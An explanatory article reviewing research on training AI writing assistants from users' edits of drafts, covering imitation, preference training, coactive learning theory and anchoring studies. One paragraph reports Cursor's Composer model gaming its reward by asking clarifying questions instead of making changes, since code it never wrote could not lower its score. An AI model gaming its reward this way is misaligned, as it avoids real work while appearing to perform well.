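# How AI drafts influence users' edits, and what those edits reveal about preferences

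## How edits to AI drafts become training data

AI writing assistants produce text for people to send or publish as their own, such as an email reply, an article summary, or a paragraph of a report. A draft is text that the assistant offers before the person has written their own version, whether it is a phrase or a whole document. An edit is the change from the draft to the text the person keeps. Companies and researchers collect drafts with their edited versions because the pairs cost little to gather and seem to show what people want. They use the pairs to adapt the assistant to a single user or to all of them. A system that infers what people want from their behaviour and adjusts its output to match is a preference learner. How much a preference learner can learn from edits is disputed, because people have already read the draft when they edit it.

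Suppose a user asks an assistant for an email to move a meeting with a client. On a formality scale from 0 to 10, the email this user would have written alone scores 2, with a first name, a question and a thank-you. The assistant's draft scores 8. The user changes a few words and sends a version that scores 7.4. The assistant's log contains the request, the draft and the sent email, but not the email that would have scored 2, because the user never wrote it. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 81 people, whose edits moved the drafts towards their own style but left them closer to the AI's.

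A preference learner could interpret this edit in three ways when estimating how formal the user wants emails to be. The user chose to send 7.4, so they may prefer 7.4. Their only change lowered the formality, so they may prefer something below 8, though the edit doesn't show how far below. The change was small, so 8 may have been nearly right. Each interpretation is the basis of a training method, but none of them points to 2 in particular.

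### Measuring an edit

Researchers usually measure an edit's size by edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Turning "Kind regards, Sam" into "Thanks, Sam" takes one word substitution and one word deletion, so the distance is 2. Some researchers count tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, instead of words. Many divide the distance by the length of the text to compare long and short texts fairly.

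If the formal email is sixty words long and the user replaces "enquire" with "ask" and "Yours sincerely" with "Best wishes", they have made three word substitutions. The edit distance is 3, or 0.05 after dividing by length. Rewriting the email as this user would have written it alone would change nearly every word, for a distance close to 60.

Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, use edit distance as a proxy for the user's effort, but it is a weaker guide to whether the text suited the user. In their experiment, 30 people rated the suitability of AI-written summaries from 0 to 100, then revised them for an audience of either children or busy managers. Summaries with higher ratings tended to receive smaller edits, but the correlation was only −0.32. Edit distance also ignores what kind of change someone made. For example,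 in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), two haiku about hot dogs that a language model wrote from identical instructions were 17 edits apart, while one of them was only 16 edits from a plain one-sentence summary.

### Three ways to train on a draft and its edit

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, described a setup that later work builds on. In each round, a user makes a request, the assistant writes a draft, the user edits it, and the system receives a penalty equal to the edit distance. The goal is to minimize the total penalty over all rounds. They conjectured that users have hidden preferences that drive their edits. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, later pointed out that a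 single draft and its edited version provide three different kinds of training signal.

The most direct method is imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer adjusts the model to make the edited text more probable as a response to the original request, without using the draft. From the email, a model learns to write at 7.4 for this user. That is correct if the user kept editing until the email was as they wanted it. If they stopped partway, the model learns to imitate text that still isn't what they wanted.

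Preference training keeps the draft as the rejected text in a comparison. Because the user turned the draft into the edited text, the developer assumes that the user prefers the edited one. Direct preference optimization, a common method of this kind, adjusts the model to favour the edited text over the draft more than it did before training. From the email, the model learns only that 7.4 is better than 8. An ideal of 7, 5 or 2 would fit that comparison equally well, so Misra and colleagues see the method as a remedy when users only partly improve a draft. The comparison is still narrow, because the user makes one text by reworking the other, and an email at 2 is never one of the options. When developers hire annotators to compare two texts, the model has typically generated both independently.

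Edit distance can also serve as a penalty. The developer trains the model to keep the penalty low through reinforcement learning, in which a numerical score steers the model towards some outputs and away from others. The score applies to the draft, and the edited text is used only to measure its distance from the draft. Changing three words out of sixty gives a low penalty, so the draft at 8 looks close to right. A draft at 2 might have needed no edits, but the log doesn't contain one for the model to learn from.

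The methods diverge further when the user changes nothing, which Misra and colleagues call an empty edit. Imitation then teaches the model to repeat its own draft. Preference training has nothing to work with, because the two texts are identical. By the cost measure the draft was perfect. Yet an untouched draft can also come from a user who barely looked at it, and Gröner and Chiou read it that way when they excluded 16 participants who had left the first summary as it was. (Looser exclusions did not much alter their conclusions.)

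Misra and colleagues compared imitation with preference training, using language models to simulate users. Each simulated user had a list of preferences, such as "brief" or "respectful". A strong user edited drafts to satisfy the whole list, while a weak user edited for only some of the items each time. Every test used a strong user, even when the training edits came from a weak one. The paper reports the average edit distance on new tasks, divided by draft length. For article summaries, this was 0.95 without training. Imitation lowered it to 0.54 with the strong user's edits, but only to 0.93 with the weak user's. Preference training raised it to 1.08 with the strong user's edits and lowered it to 0.83 with the weak user's. For emails, preference training reached 0.34 with either user's edits, compared with 0.42 and 0.45 for imitation.

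Half-finished edits therefore harm a system that copies them more than one that learns only a direction from them. However, the simulation covers only one kind of half-finished editing, in which a weak user's preferences stay the same whatever the draft contains. The proofs in the same work also assume that edits lean towards one fixed ideal.

A system can learn a user's preferences from edits without retraining the model. In CIPHER, a method developed by Gao and colleagues, a language model explains each sizeable edit in a short phrase, such as a preference for bullet points. CIPHER then adds the phrases from similar past tasks to the instructions for the next draft. Over 200 rounds, it cut total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that did not learn from edits. GPT-4 simulated the user in these tests, with preferences the researchers had specified.

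### Systems that adapt to edits

Working systems now learn from real people's edits. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that drafts and sends emails to organise seminars. It condenses each of the user's edits into a short statement, which it stores and uses in later rounds. Ten people tried it on simulated tasks over two days, and two organisers used it to arrange three real events. One participant reported that the system had picked up their style, "so I edited fewer times this time". Fewer edits could reflect better drafts, but they could also reflect growing trust. Another participant expected to step in less once the system had proved consistent.

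Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions at commercial scale. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company turns these reactions into rewards and can release an updated model as often as every five hours. In a test of an improved version, one measure, how often the model's code stayed in users' projects, rose by 2.28%. Part of the reward depended on the code changes the model made, and the model increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky changes, since code it never wrote could not lower its reward. Cursor's staff noticed this unwanted habit and changed the reward.

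### Anchoring

All of these systems learn from what a user did with a draft in view. Psychologists had shown decades earlier that a starting point can sway people's final answers. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people estimated quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The experimenters first spun a wheel of fortune to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 among those who got 10, and 45 among those who got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman called it anchoring, and held that people usually adjust too little from the starting value.

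Unlike the wheel's number, which participants had watched come up at random, an AI draft is written for the task and may well be good. Another of the 1974 experiments is more like editing a draft, because the students in it started from something sensible. These high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman's interpretation is that the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated too little from the result.

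In writing, anchoring means that a person's final text is closer to the draft than their unaided text would be, where unaided text is what they would write for the same task without seeing a draft. The unaided email is six points from the draft, and the sent email is 0.6 points from it. Unlike an estimate of a percentage, an email's formality can't be checked against a correct value, so measuring the draft's influence requires a comparison with unaided text, which ordinary logs lack.

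Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues compared editing a draft with writing from scratch in a single case, using a language model as the writer. The model was given a summary of an encyclopedia article on hot dogs, written as questions and answers because of a mistaken guess about the user's taste, and was told to edit it into a style for young children. The edited version used simpler words and called the food "yummy", but it kept all four questions. When the model wrote for the same audience directly from the article, it produced two ordinary paragraphs. A system that imitated the edited version would keep writing questions and answers for a user who never asked for them.

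### What the user wanted before and after

A user's prior preference is what they wanted from the text before reading the draft. After reading and reworking the draft, they may want something else, for this email or for later ones. The edit from 8 to 7.4 comes between the two, and it may reflect the earlier preference, the later one, or a mixture of both with haste. If the same user wrote to the same client a week later without the assistant, an email at 2 would be some evidence that the old preference had survived, and an email at 6 would suggest that the draft had changed it.

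A user's prior preference can also differ from what they write unaided. Someone may write at a formality of 2 but wish for 6, because formal prose comes slowly to them or because they are working in a second language. The draft at 8 gives them formality they wanted but could not easily produce.

Four accounts offer to explain why the email went out at 7.4:

- Edits reveal what users already wanted: the draft fell short of a standard the user held beforehand, and the change shows what that standard was.
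- Drafts hold edits back: the user still wanted an email near 2 but stopped at an acceptable one, whether to save effort or because the draft made other versions harder to think of.
- Users approve of the draft: having read the formal version, the user judged it good, perhaps better than their own would have been, and left most of it alone for that reason.
- Drafts change users: reading and reworking the formal email altered what the user wants from such emails, or what they believe clients expect.

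The same editing behavior often has more than one possible explanation. In the studies behind *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers were instructed to edit an AI-written paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion. Their edits were much rarer and smaller than the researchers had expected. The writers may have approved of the text, been reluctant to do more work, or changed their opinion while reading.

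Several explanations can apply to the same email. The user may delete "enquire" because they have always disliked the word, leave a stiff second paragraph because they have a call in five minutes, and keep the opening line because it is better than anything they would have written. The draft may also lead them to think that clients deserve more formality than they used to get.

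## The case that edits reveal what users already wanted

Editing takes effort and users have to live with the result, so they usually have a reason for changing a draft. Misra and colleagues contrast users, who edit because they need the text, with annotators, whom developers pay to compare texts they will never use. A user who emails a client to move a meeting has to deal with that client afterwards, and is unlikely to replace "Yours sincerely" with "Best wishes" on a whim.

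An edit is also specific. A low rating would show that something was wrong with the email, but the edit shows which words were wrong and what the user prefers. People often can't supply this information in advance. Misra and colleagues note that users leave preferences out of their requests and may not be aware of all of them. For example, a user may delete "enquire" every time they see it but never think to ask the AI to avoid the word.

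On this account, an edit moves the draft towards a preference the user had before seeing it, even if only part of the way, as in the change from 8 to 7.4.

Baumler and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from people. Their participants wrote personal texts such as wedding vows and apology letters, some alone and some by editing an AI draft. The researchers then compared the texts' styles using a model that recognises authors by their writing. Editing moved the drafts further towards the participant's own unaided style than towards other participants' styles. Deleting machine-sounding phrases alone should have moved the drafts about equally towards everyone's style, so the edits also reflected something individual that appears in the participant's unaided writing. However, the edited drafts remained well short of the participant's own style, and the conditions favoured careful editing.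 Participants chose tasks where style mattered to them, were told to make the draft reflect their own style, and spent at least two minutes on each task.

### Hidden preferences and simulated users

Gao and colleagues assume in their setup that a user's edits come from a hidden preference, that a few words can describe it, and that an assistant that knew it would write the drafts needing the fewest edits. The preference depends on the kind of document. In the summary task, the user wants Wikipedia pages summarized as bullet points and news articles as stories for young children. In the email task, the user wants messages about personal problems to be informal, with no closing, and reports to superiors to have a professional greeting. The assistant sees the document but not its category, so it has to work out which preference applies.

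GPT-4 simulates the user in two steps. It first judges whether the draft satisfies the preference, then edits the draft only if it does not. Gao and colleagues added the first step because GPT-4 otherwise edited every draft, including those that already satisfied the preference.

Because the researchers chose the preferences, they could compare their method, CIPHER, with an assistant that was given them. That assistant cut total edit distance by 86% for summaries and 94% for emails, while CIPHER cut it by 31% and 73%. For summaries, both methods that learned a single preference for all documents led to more editing than no learning at all. Even for a user whose preferences never change, an edit is informative only together with its context, since wanting bullet points in study notes doesn't mean wanting them in a children's story.

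An assistant can apparently reduce editing without identifying what the user wanted. Gao and colleagues tested four versions of CIPHER, and in both tasks the version that identified the right preference most often also had the highest edit distance. Those differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, using the same benchmark, also found only a weak correlation between the quality of the inferred preferences and the quality of the writing. They attributed the weak correlation to the measures, the editing procedure and the choice of preferences.

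Gao and colleagues also had three people edit summaries. The summaries CIPHER wrote needed about twice as much editing as those written with the true preferences (total edit distances of 211 and 98). But the researchers told the editors which preference to edit towards, so the exercise could not show whether people's edits reveal their own preferences.

### Why partial edits can be enough

Misra and colleagues worked out what has to be true of users for edits to be good training data. They describe a user by q(y′ | x, y), the probability that a user who made request x and received draft y ends up with the text y′. If the user leaves the draft alone, y′ equals y. They compare this behaviour with an ideal distribution, here written p(y | x), the probability that an ideal assistant would write y in reply to x.

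Their main assumption is the balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = p(y′ | x) / p(y | x)

The left side compares how often users change y into y′ with how often they change y′ into y. If an ideal assistant would write y′ three times as often as y, users must change y into y′ three times as often as the reverse. The equation restricts only this ratio, so users may make both changes often or both rarely.

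The second assumption is that the user has at least a minimum probability, γ, of ending up with the best text, whatever the draft. γ is high for users who rewrite thoroughly and low for users who make small edits.

An example that is not in the paper illustrates the assumptions. Suppose the email has only two possible versions, informal and formal, and the user's prior preference is for the informal one three times out of four. The untrained assistant writes the informal version 10% of the time. A thorough user, who rewrites every draft to suit themselves, turns a formal draft into an informal one with probability 0.75 and an informal draft into a formal one with probability 0.25. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, as the balance equation requires. A reluctant user leaves 80% of all drafts alone and treats the rest as the thorough user would, so the probabilities fall to 0.15 and 0.05,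 but their ratio is still 3.

Imitation works well with only one of these users. The thorough user's final emails are informal 75% of the time, so a model that copies them matches that user's preference. The reluctant user's final emails are informal only 23% of the time, and a model that copies them will reproduce that rate. More data from the reluctant user would not help, because the proportion of informal emails would still not match the user's preference.

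Misra and colleagues' contraction lemma generalises the point. It uses total variation distance, which is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that never produce the same text. Under both assumptions, editing brings the texts closer to the ideal by at least a fixed proportion:

distance(edited texts, ideal) ≤ (1 − γ) × distance(drafts, ideal)

The proof has two steps. First, if the drafts already followed the ideal distribution, the balance equation implies that edits in opposite directions would cancel out, so editing would leave the distribution unchanged. Second, the user reaches the best text from any draft with probability at least γ. That share of outcomes is the same whether the drafts came from the assistant or from the ideal distribution, so only the remaining 1 − γ can differ. In the example, the reluctant user's edits reduce the distance from the ideal distribution from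 0.65 to 0.52.

A model trained to imitate the edited texts approaches their distribution, including any remaining gap between those texts and the ideal. Misra and colleagues' bound on the model's error therefore contains a term proportional to 1 − γ, which does not shrink with more data. The smaller the users' edits, the larger this term can be.

Preference training depends on the ratio instead. Among the emails that the reluctant user changes, changes from formal to informal outnumber the reverse by 27 to 1, because the assistant drafts nine times as many formal emails as informal ones and the user is three times as likely to change a formal one. The ratio is the same for the thorough user. Direct preference optimization measures preferences relative to what the original model would write, which removes the factor of nine and leaves 3 to 1, the user's prior preference. The reluctance cancels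 out, so the bound for preference training does not contain γ, but it does require the logged comparisons to cover the relevant texts well enough.

In one step of the proof, Misra and colleagues treat the logged comparisons as if the user had drawn each final text from the ideal distribution regardless of the draft. When a user leaves most drafts unedited, the comparisons still indicate the right preferences, but there are fewer of them, so training can need more logs than the bound implies.

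The next table compares these predictions with Misra and colleagues' tests, in which the strong user edits for every preference and the weak user edits for only some. The table shows edit distance relative to draft length, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
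| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference training | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, imitation suffers more from the weak user's edits than preference training does, but this is weaker support than it appears. Imitation's results on the weak user's summaries varied widely across three runs. When a different language model played the user in the tests, imitation and preference training were almost level on those summaries, at 0.77 and 0.78. The theory also doesn't explain why preference training on the strong user's summaries did worse than no training with both test users. A practical fault may be the cause, since models with preference training tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the output.

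### When reluctance depends on the draft

Misra and colleagues define the ideal distribution, p, in terms of users' edits. A text is probable under p if users edit it little and the original model was reasonably likely to write it. Treating p as the user's prior preference also requires assuming that people leave alone what they already wanted. The balance equation then has to hold between a user's edits and their prior preference, and whether it does depends on why the user leaves drafts alone.

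The next table extends the two-email example. Its figures are calculated from the balance equation and are not from the paper. In every row, the user's prior preference is for the informal version three times out of four, so the ratio should be 3.

| How the user edits | Probability of changing formal to informal | Probability of changing informal to formal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites every draft to suit themselves | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
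| Leaves 80% of all drafts alone | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 |
| Leaves alone 95% of formal drafts and 60% of informal ones | 0.0375 | 0.10 | 0.375 |
| Wants the informal version only 30% of the time after reading a formal draft | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 |

Suppose that formal drafts look finished, so the user leaves them alone more often than informal ones. The user's prior preference is still for informal emails 75% of the time, but they now change formal emails to informal ones only 0.375 times as often as the reverse. Preference training would produce an estimate that the user wants informal emails 27% of the time. No one could detect the mistake from the log, because a different user who really did want informal emails 27% of the time, and left about 86% of all drafts alone, would make the same edits.

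The user in the last row edits freely, but reading a formal draft changes what they want, and the ratio falls to 1.2. A change of mind doesn't always violate the balance equation. If every draft, formal or informal, were equally likely to persuade the user to want that version, the figures would match those of a user who is equally reluctant to edit any draft, and a reader of the log could not tell the two users apart.

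The equation can also hold when there are many possible texts and the user avoids large changes to the draft, as long as they are as unwilling to change one text into another as to do the reverse. It fails when some drafts discourage editing or change people's minds more than others do. Misra and colleagues' only worked example is a user whose final text has the same probabilities whatever the draft, so the draft has no influence on it.

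### Learning from slight improvements

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, had earlier shown that a system can learn from incomplete corrections without anything like the balance equation. In coactive learning, the system presents an object in each round, such as a list of search results or a translation, and the user returns an improved version that need not be the best possible. Each object has a utility, U, which measures how good it is for the user and which the system never observes. Feedback is strictly α-informative if it achieves at least a fraction α of the improvement that was possible:

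U(returned) − U(presented) ≥ α × [U(best) − U(presented)]

Suppose the email user loses one unit of utility for each point of formality away from 2. The draft at 8 is six units below the best email, and the edit to 7.4 recovers 0.6 units, a tenth of that gap, so it satisfies the condition with α at 0.1. Slack is the amount by which feedback falls short of the condition. If the user sends the next draft at 8 unchanged, the improvement is zero but the condition requires 0.6, so the slack is 0.6.

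The system's average regret is the utility that users lose, per round, because it presented its own choice instead of the best object. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that a simple algorithm keeps this loss within a limit after T rounds:

average regret ≤ (average slack) / α + 2R‖w‖ / (α√T)

The algorithm scores each object by a weighted sum of its features and presents the one with the highest score. It then adjusts the weights towards the features of the user's version and away from those of the version it presented. R is a limit on the size of the features, and ‖w‖ is the size of the weights that describe the user's true utility.

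Without slack, the average regret falls towards zero however small the improvements are, but smaller improvements take longer. At α = 0.1, the bound takes a hundred times as many rounds to reach the same level as at α = 1. The slowdown was much milder in a simulated search task, where users who met only the weaker condition often improved results more than it required.

The proof limits the total improvement that users can make. Because the system always presents the object it scores highest, the size of its weights grows no faster than √T. Each improvement by a user also moves the weights further in the direction of the true ones. The total improvement therefore grows no faster than √T, and since each improvement is at least a fraction α of what was possible, neither does the total loss. Shivaswamy and Joachims also showed that no algorithm can beat this rate in general.

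Untouched drafts weaken the guarantee because they add slack. If the user left every draft at 8 unchanged, the average slack of 0.6 divided by an α of 0.1 would give 6, the entire distance to the best email, and more rounds would not reduce it. Under this theory, users can stop editing early, but they have to make some progress on poor drafts. If edits improve drafts on average, a similar guarantee holds for expected regret, so an occasional bad edit does no lasting harm.

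To check whether people give such feedback, Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students who had answered ten questions with Google. They reordered each list of results to put the ones the student had clicked at the top. The new list was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%, according to rankings by five human assessors. The feedback stayed accurate even for students who had received deliberately degraded results, with the top ten in reverse order or the first two swapped. However, clicking a link takes less work than rewriting a paragraph, and assessors can agree more easily on which page answers a question than on how formal someone else's email should be.

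Coactive learning also assumes that the user's true weights stay the same. If a formal draft changed what the user wanted, the best email would change too, and the guarantee would no longer apply to the email they wanted before.

### What simulated users cannot show

Most of the evidence that assistants can learn preferences from edits comes from simulated users, whose preferences the researchers fixed in advance. In the tests by Gao and colleagues and by Misra and colleagues, a language model receives the same description of the preference every time it edits a given kind of document. The drafts cannot change that description, so the tests cannot detect preference shift. They cannot detect anchoring either, because they score the distance between the draft and the edited text. If a user kept too much of the draft, that distance would shrink and the assistant would appear to have improved.

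Gröner and Chiou ran a simplified version of Gao and colleagues' setup, first with GPT-4o as the user and then with people. In the simulation, two methods of learning from edits outperformed an assistant that didn't learn after one round. With people, one method brought no significant improvement over ten summaries. With the other, edits got smaller, but everyone in that group appeared to have mainly cut sentences and reworded little, and the researchers saw signs of fatigue. They concluded that neither method had helped. GPT-4o's edits were more extreme and more consistent than people's, which made its preferences easier to infer. Its revised summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's.

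The experiment had only 8 to 13 people in each group and used simpler algorithms than CIPHER, so it is weak evidence that learning from people's edits fails. It is stronger evidence that success with simulated users may not carry over to real ones. Research on AI agents that carry out tasks for users has found similar differences between simulated and real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people and found the simulated ones too cooperative and too uniform in style, which inflated the agents' success rates. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated shoppers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on the hardest ones.

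A defender of the account can reply that simulations test only whether a method can recover a preference when one exists. To check that, researchers need to know the preference in advance, which they don't with real users. The defender can add that the theory doesn't require people to correct everything they dislike, since preference training and coactive learning both allow for people who stop early. And the people in Baumler and colleagues' study did edit towards the style they used when writing alone.

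The reply is fair, but it doesn't settle whether real users are equally reluctant to edit every draft, or whether they still want the same thing after reading one. Misra and colleagues left a study with people to future work.

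## The case that drafts hold edits back

Suppose the user who sent the email at 7.4 still wanted one near 2. The draft didn't change their preference, but they stopped editing long before the email matched it. Their edit then shows the direction of the change they wanted but understates its size.

Psychologists have a score for how strongly a starting value holds someone. In a procedure that *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes, people first estimate a quantity unaided, then see an anchor and estimate again. The score is the share of the distance to the anchor that the second estimate covers:

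anchoring score = (final − unaided) / (anchor − unaided)

A score of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the person adopted it. The email's score is (7.4 − 2) / (8 − 2), or 0.9.

### Why people might stop early

At least four mechanisms could produce a high score. They differ in what would make the user edit more.

| Mechanism | What happens with the email | What should increase editing |
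|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | The user makes the email less formal bit by bit and stops at the first version that seems plausible | More time to think, or a higher price for getting it wrong |
| Effort cost | The user would like a 2 but decides that 7.4 will do | Easier ways to make large changes |
| Priming | The formal wording brings more formal wording to mind, so casual phrases don't occur to the user | Writing something before seeing the draft |
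| Failure to notice | The user reads past a stiff second paragraph | Pointing out the paragraph |

Because editing takes effort, users edit minimally, stopping once a draft is acceptable. Psychologists call settling for a good-enough solution satisficing, and *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), a paper on decisions made with AI advice, links it to anchoring. A user who accepts anything up to 7.4 should send a draft at 7 unchanged and edit a draft at 9 down to 7.4. A log of many such drafts would reveal the threshold of 7.4, but not that the user prefers 2.

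Asking the user would also help tell the mechanisms apart. Someone who left a stiff paragraph alone to save effort can say they would have preferred a more casual email, but someone who didn't notice the paragraph can't say so until they reread it.

### Weighing each change against its cost

Tversky and Kahneman treated anchoring as an error, but stopping early can be a reasonable use of limited time. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested a model in which people do exactly that. A person starts from the anchor and repeatedly considers a small change to the current estimate. As *Pause before action* describes the process, the person is more likely to accept a change when the new value is more probable and the current one less probable. With enough steps, the starting point would stop mattering. But every step takes time, and later steps tend to improve the estimate less. The best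 number of steps, n, is the one that minimizes the total cost:

total cost = (cost of time × n) + (cost of error × expected error after n steps)

The person should stop when another step would take more effort than the improvement is worth. At that point the estimate is usually still too close to the anchor.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each round of revision removes a tenth of the email's remaining distance from 2, and that the user values each point closer at one unit. The first round gains 0.6 units and the second 0.54. If the time a round takes is worth 0.55 units to the user, they revise once and send 7.4. If it is worth 0.3, they revise seven times and send about 4.9. If it is worth 0.55 but the email matters twice as much, they revise eight times and send about 4.6. The user wants a 2 in every case, so a preference learner would need to know how much the user's time was worth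 and how much the email mattered to infer this preference from the edit.

In two experiments, Lieder and colleagues independently varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted less from an anchor when the time penalty was higher and more when the error penalty was higher, whether they had generated the anchor themselves or the experimenters had supplied it. The result for supplied anchors matters more here because an AI draft is a supplied anchor, and because Tversky and Kahneman had found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect of the anchors they supplied.

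Other tests have not supported insufficient adjustment. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues formalized the idea that adjustment ends too early, and their preregistered work found no evidence that people adjust in a single direction away from an anchor. This is a problem for the idea that people move steadily away from the anchor until they run out of time, but less so for Lieder and colleagues' model, in which some of the small steps can lead back towards the anchor. Evidence on tiredness is mixed. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites an experiment in which mentally depleted people adjusted less, but found that the grogginess of waking at night did not make anchoring stronger.

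### The same sentences from different starting points

Editing a text is very different from estimating a number. To show that a draft holds edits back, an experiment has to give people different drafts for the same task and compare their final versions. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) did this with grammatical annotations. A parser is a program that works out a sentence's structure by identifying each word's head, the word it depends on, and labeling the relation between the two, such as subject or object. A companion program, the tagger, marks each word's part of speech. To test parsers, researchers need sentences with correct annotations, which they often produce by having people correct a parser's output, much as a user edits an AI draft.

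The experiment used 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. The annotators were five MIT students who had trained for two months and then annotated similar sentences for five months. For each sentence, one student wrote an annotation from scratch, a second corrected that annotation, a third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of another parser, RBG. The students took turns in each role. The correctors did not know whether a person or a program had produced the annotation they were correcting. They also had to mark each word as approved or corrected, which made it harder to skim.

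This gave three corrected versions of every sentence. Berzak and colleagues then scored both parsers against each version, measuring the percentage of words with the right head and the right relation label.

| Starting point of the corrected version | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's annotation | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

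The parsers do equally well when measured against the human-based standard, but each looks clearly better when the standard began as its own output. Measured against a standard that began as its own output, Turbo would appear to make 39% fewer errors than against the human-based one.

People disagree about grammar, so a parser would not score 100 against anyone's corrections. But ordinary disagreement can't explain why Turbo does almost five points better on its own corrected output than on RBG's. The researchers assigned students to roles at random for each sentence, so the only systematic difference between those two versions is the draft that the corrector saw. This is why the design is still useful. It detects the draft's influence without needing to know which annotation is correct, or what each corrector would have written alone. (The human-based version is not a pure measure of unaided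 work either, since it was also somebody's draft. Its correctors left about 95% of it as it was.)

The correctors might have stayed close to the parsers' output because the parsers were right. To check, the fifth student compared the versions wherever they differed, again without knowing their origin. These judges preferred the human-based version to the Turbo-based one in 62% to 64% of disagreements, depending on the kind of label, and to the RBG-based one in 57% to 61%. The same five students served as correctors and judges, on different sentences. Their corrections fell short of their own standards, since they accepted labels like those they tended to reject as judges, when they could see an alternative.

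Professional translators' final texts also vary with the draft they start from. In *Beyond Human-Only*, Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024) had linguists edit machine translations (known as post-editing) from English to German, some from a leading system and some from a middling one. Expert raters then scored the errors, with lower scores being better. Editing improved the middling system's translations from 6.45 to 3.83, and the leading system's from 3.30 to 2.98. If the editors had kept going until each text met their own standard, the two sets should have finished at about the same quality. The edited translations also remained similar in wording to the machine drafts.

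### Suggestions that save no time

People follow suggestions even when doing so saves no time, which suggests that saving effort doesn't fully explain these findings. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label excerpts from recorded conversations with the themes they contained. The main set had 200 excerpts of New Yorkers talking about COVID-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible themes. Some workers labelled the excerpts unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

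The overlap between the workers' majority labels and GPT-4's was 40% when they worked unaided and between 81% and 87% when they saw the suggestions. GPT-4 also seemed to become much more accurate. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds labels people did not choose or misses ones they did, rose from 0.47 to 0.79. GPT-4's labels were the same in both calculations, and only the human labels used to score them had changed. One label, for speakers who based vaccine decisions on data, went from 4 uses to 19, so an analyst would have gone from calling this motive rare to calling it common.

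The workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's. Those who saw suggestions also had to rate them, which may account for the extra time, but nothing indicates they were rushing. They failed simple comprehension checks no more often than workers who saw none. In two of the three formats, the suggestions appeared as a line of text under the excerpt and workers still had to select every label themselves, so following a suggestion took no fewer clicks, though it may have required less thought.

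The format affected how strongly people agreed. When the interface highlighted the suggested labels in advance, the overlap between GPT-4's labels and the labels all five workers chose was 38%, compared with 8% for unaided workers.

These results fit insufficient adjustment or priming better than a wish to avoid typing. But some workers may have learned from GPT-4 what a theme covered and sincerely agreed with its choices. The themes were open to interpretation, the workers rated the suggestions as fairly helpful, and most groups that saw them reported understanding the task better. The experiment shows that suggestions strongly influence people's choices, but because there were no correct answers to check against, it can't show that people went against their own judgement.

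### Faults that editors miss

Editors can't correct faults they don't notice, and polished writing makes faults harder to notice. In *BlAInded by Fluency*, Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026) asked 12 translation students to post-edit GPT-5's French translation of a British newspaper editorial of about 600 words. Six students received a fairly literal version, and the other six received one that GPT-5 had been instructed to write with varied vocabulary and natural French expressions. All of them had 110 minutes.

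The students left 49.2% of the errors in the literal version untouched, compared with 70.8% in the idiomatic version. They successfully corrected 30.6% of the errors in the literal version and 15.2% in the idiomatic one. In one passage, the idiomatic version turned "European populations" into a smooth French phrase for public opinion, dropping the word "European", and three of the six students did not restore it. With so few students and only one editorial, part of the gap could come from differences between the groups. Haste probably doesn't explain the missed errors, because the students had plenty of time.

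Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested more directly whether professional translators notice errors. They planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed negations and altered numbers, in machine translations. Translators who were shown highlights on possible errors edited 16% to 20% more of the planted errors than those who saw no highlights. Failure to notice therefore explains some under-editing even among professionals. Highlights can also prompt extra edits. Translators into Italian edited more than twice as much text with highlights as without, but translators into Dutch edited a third less.

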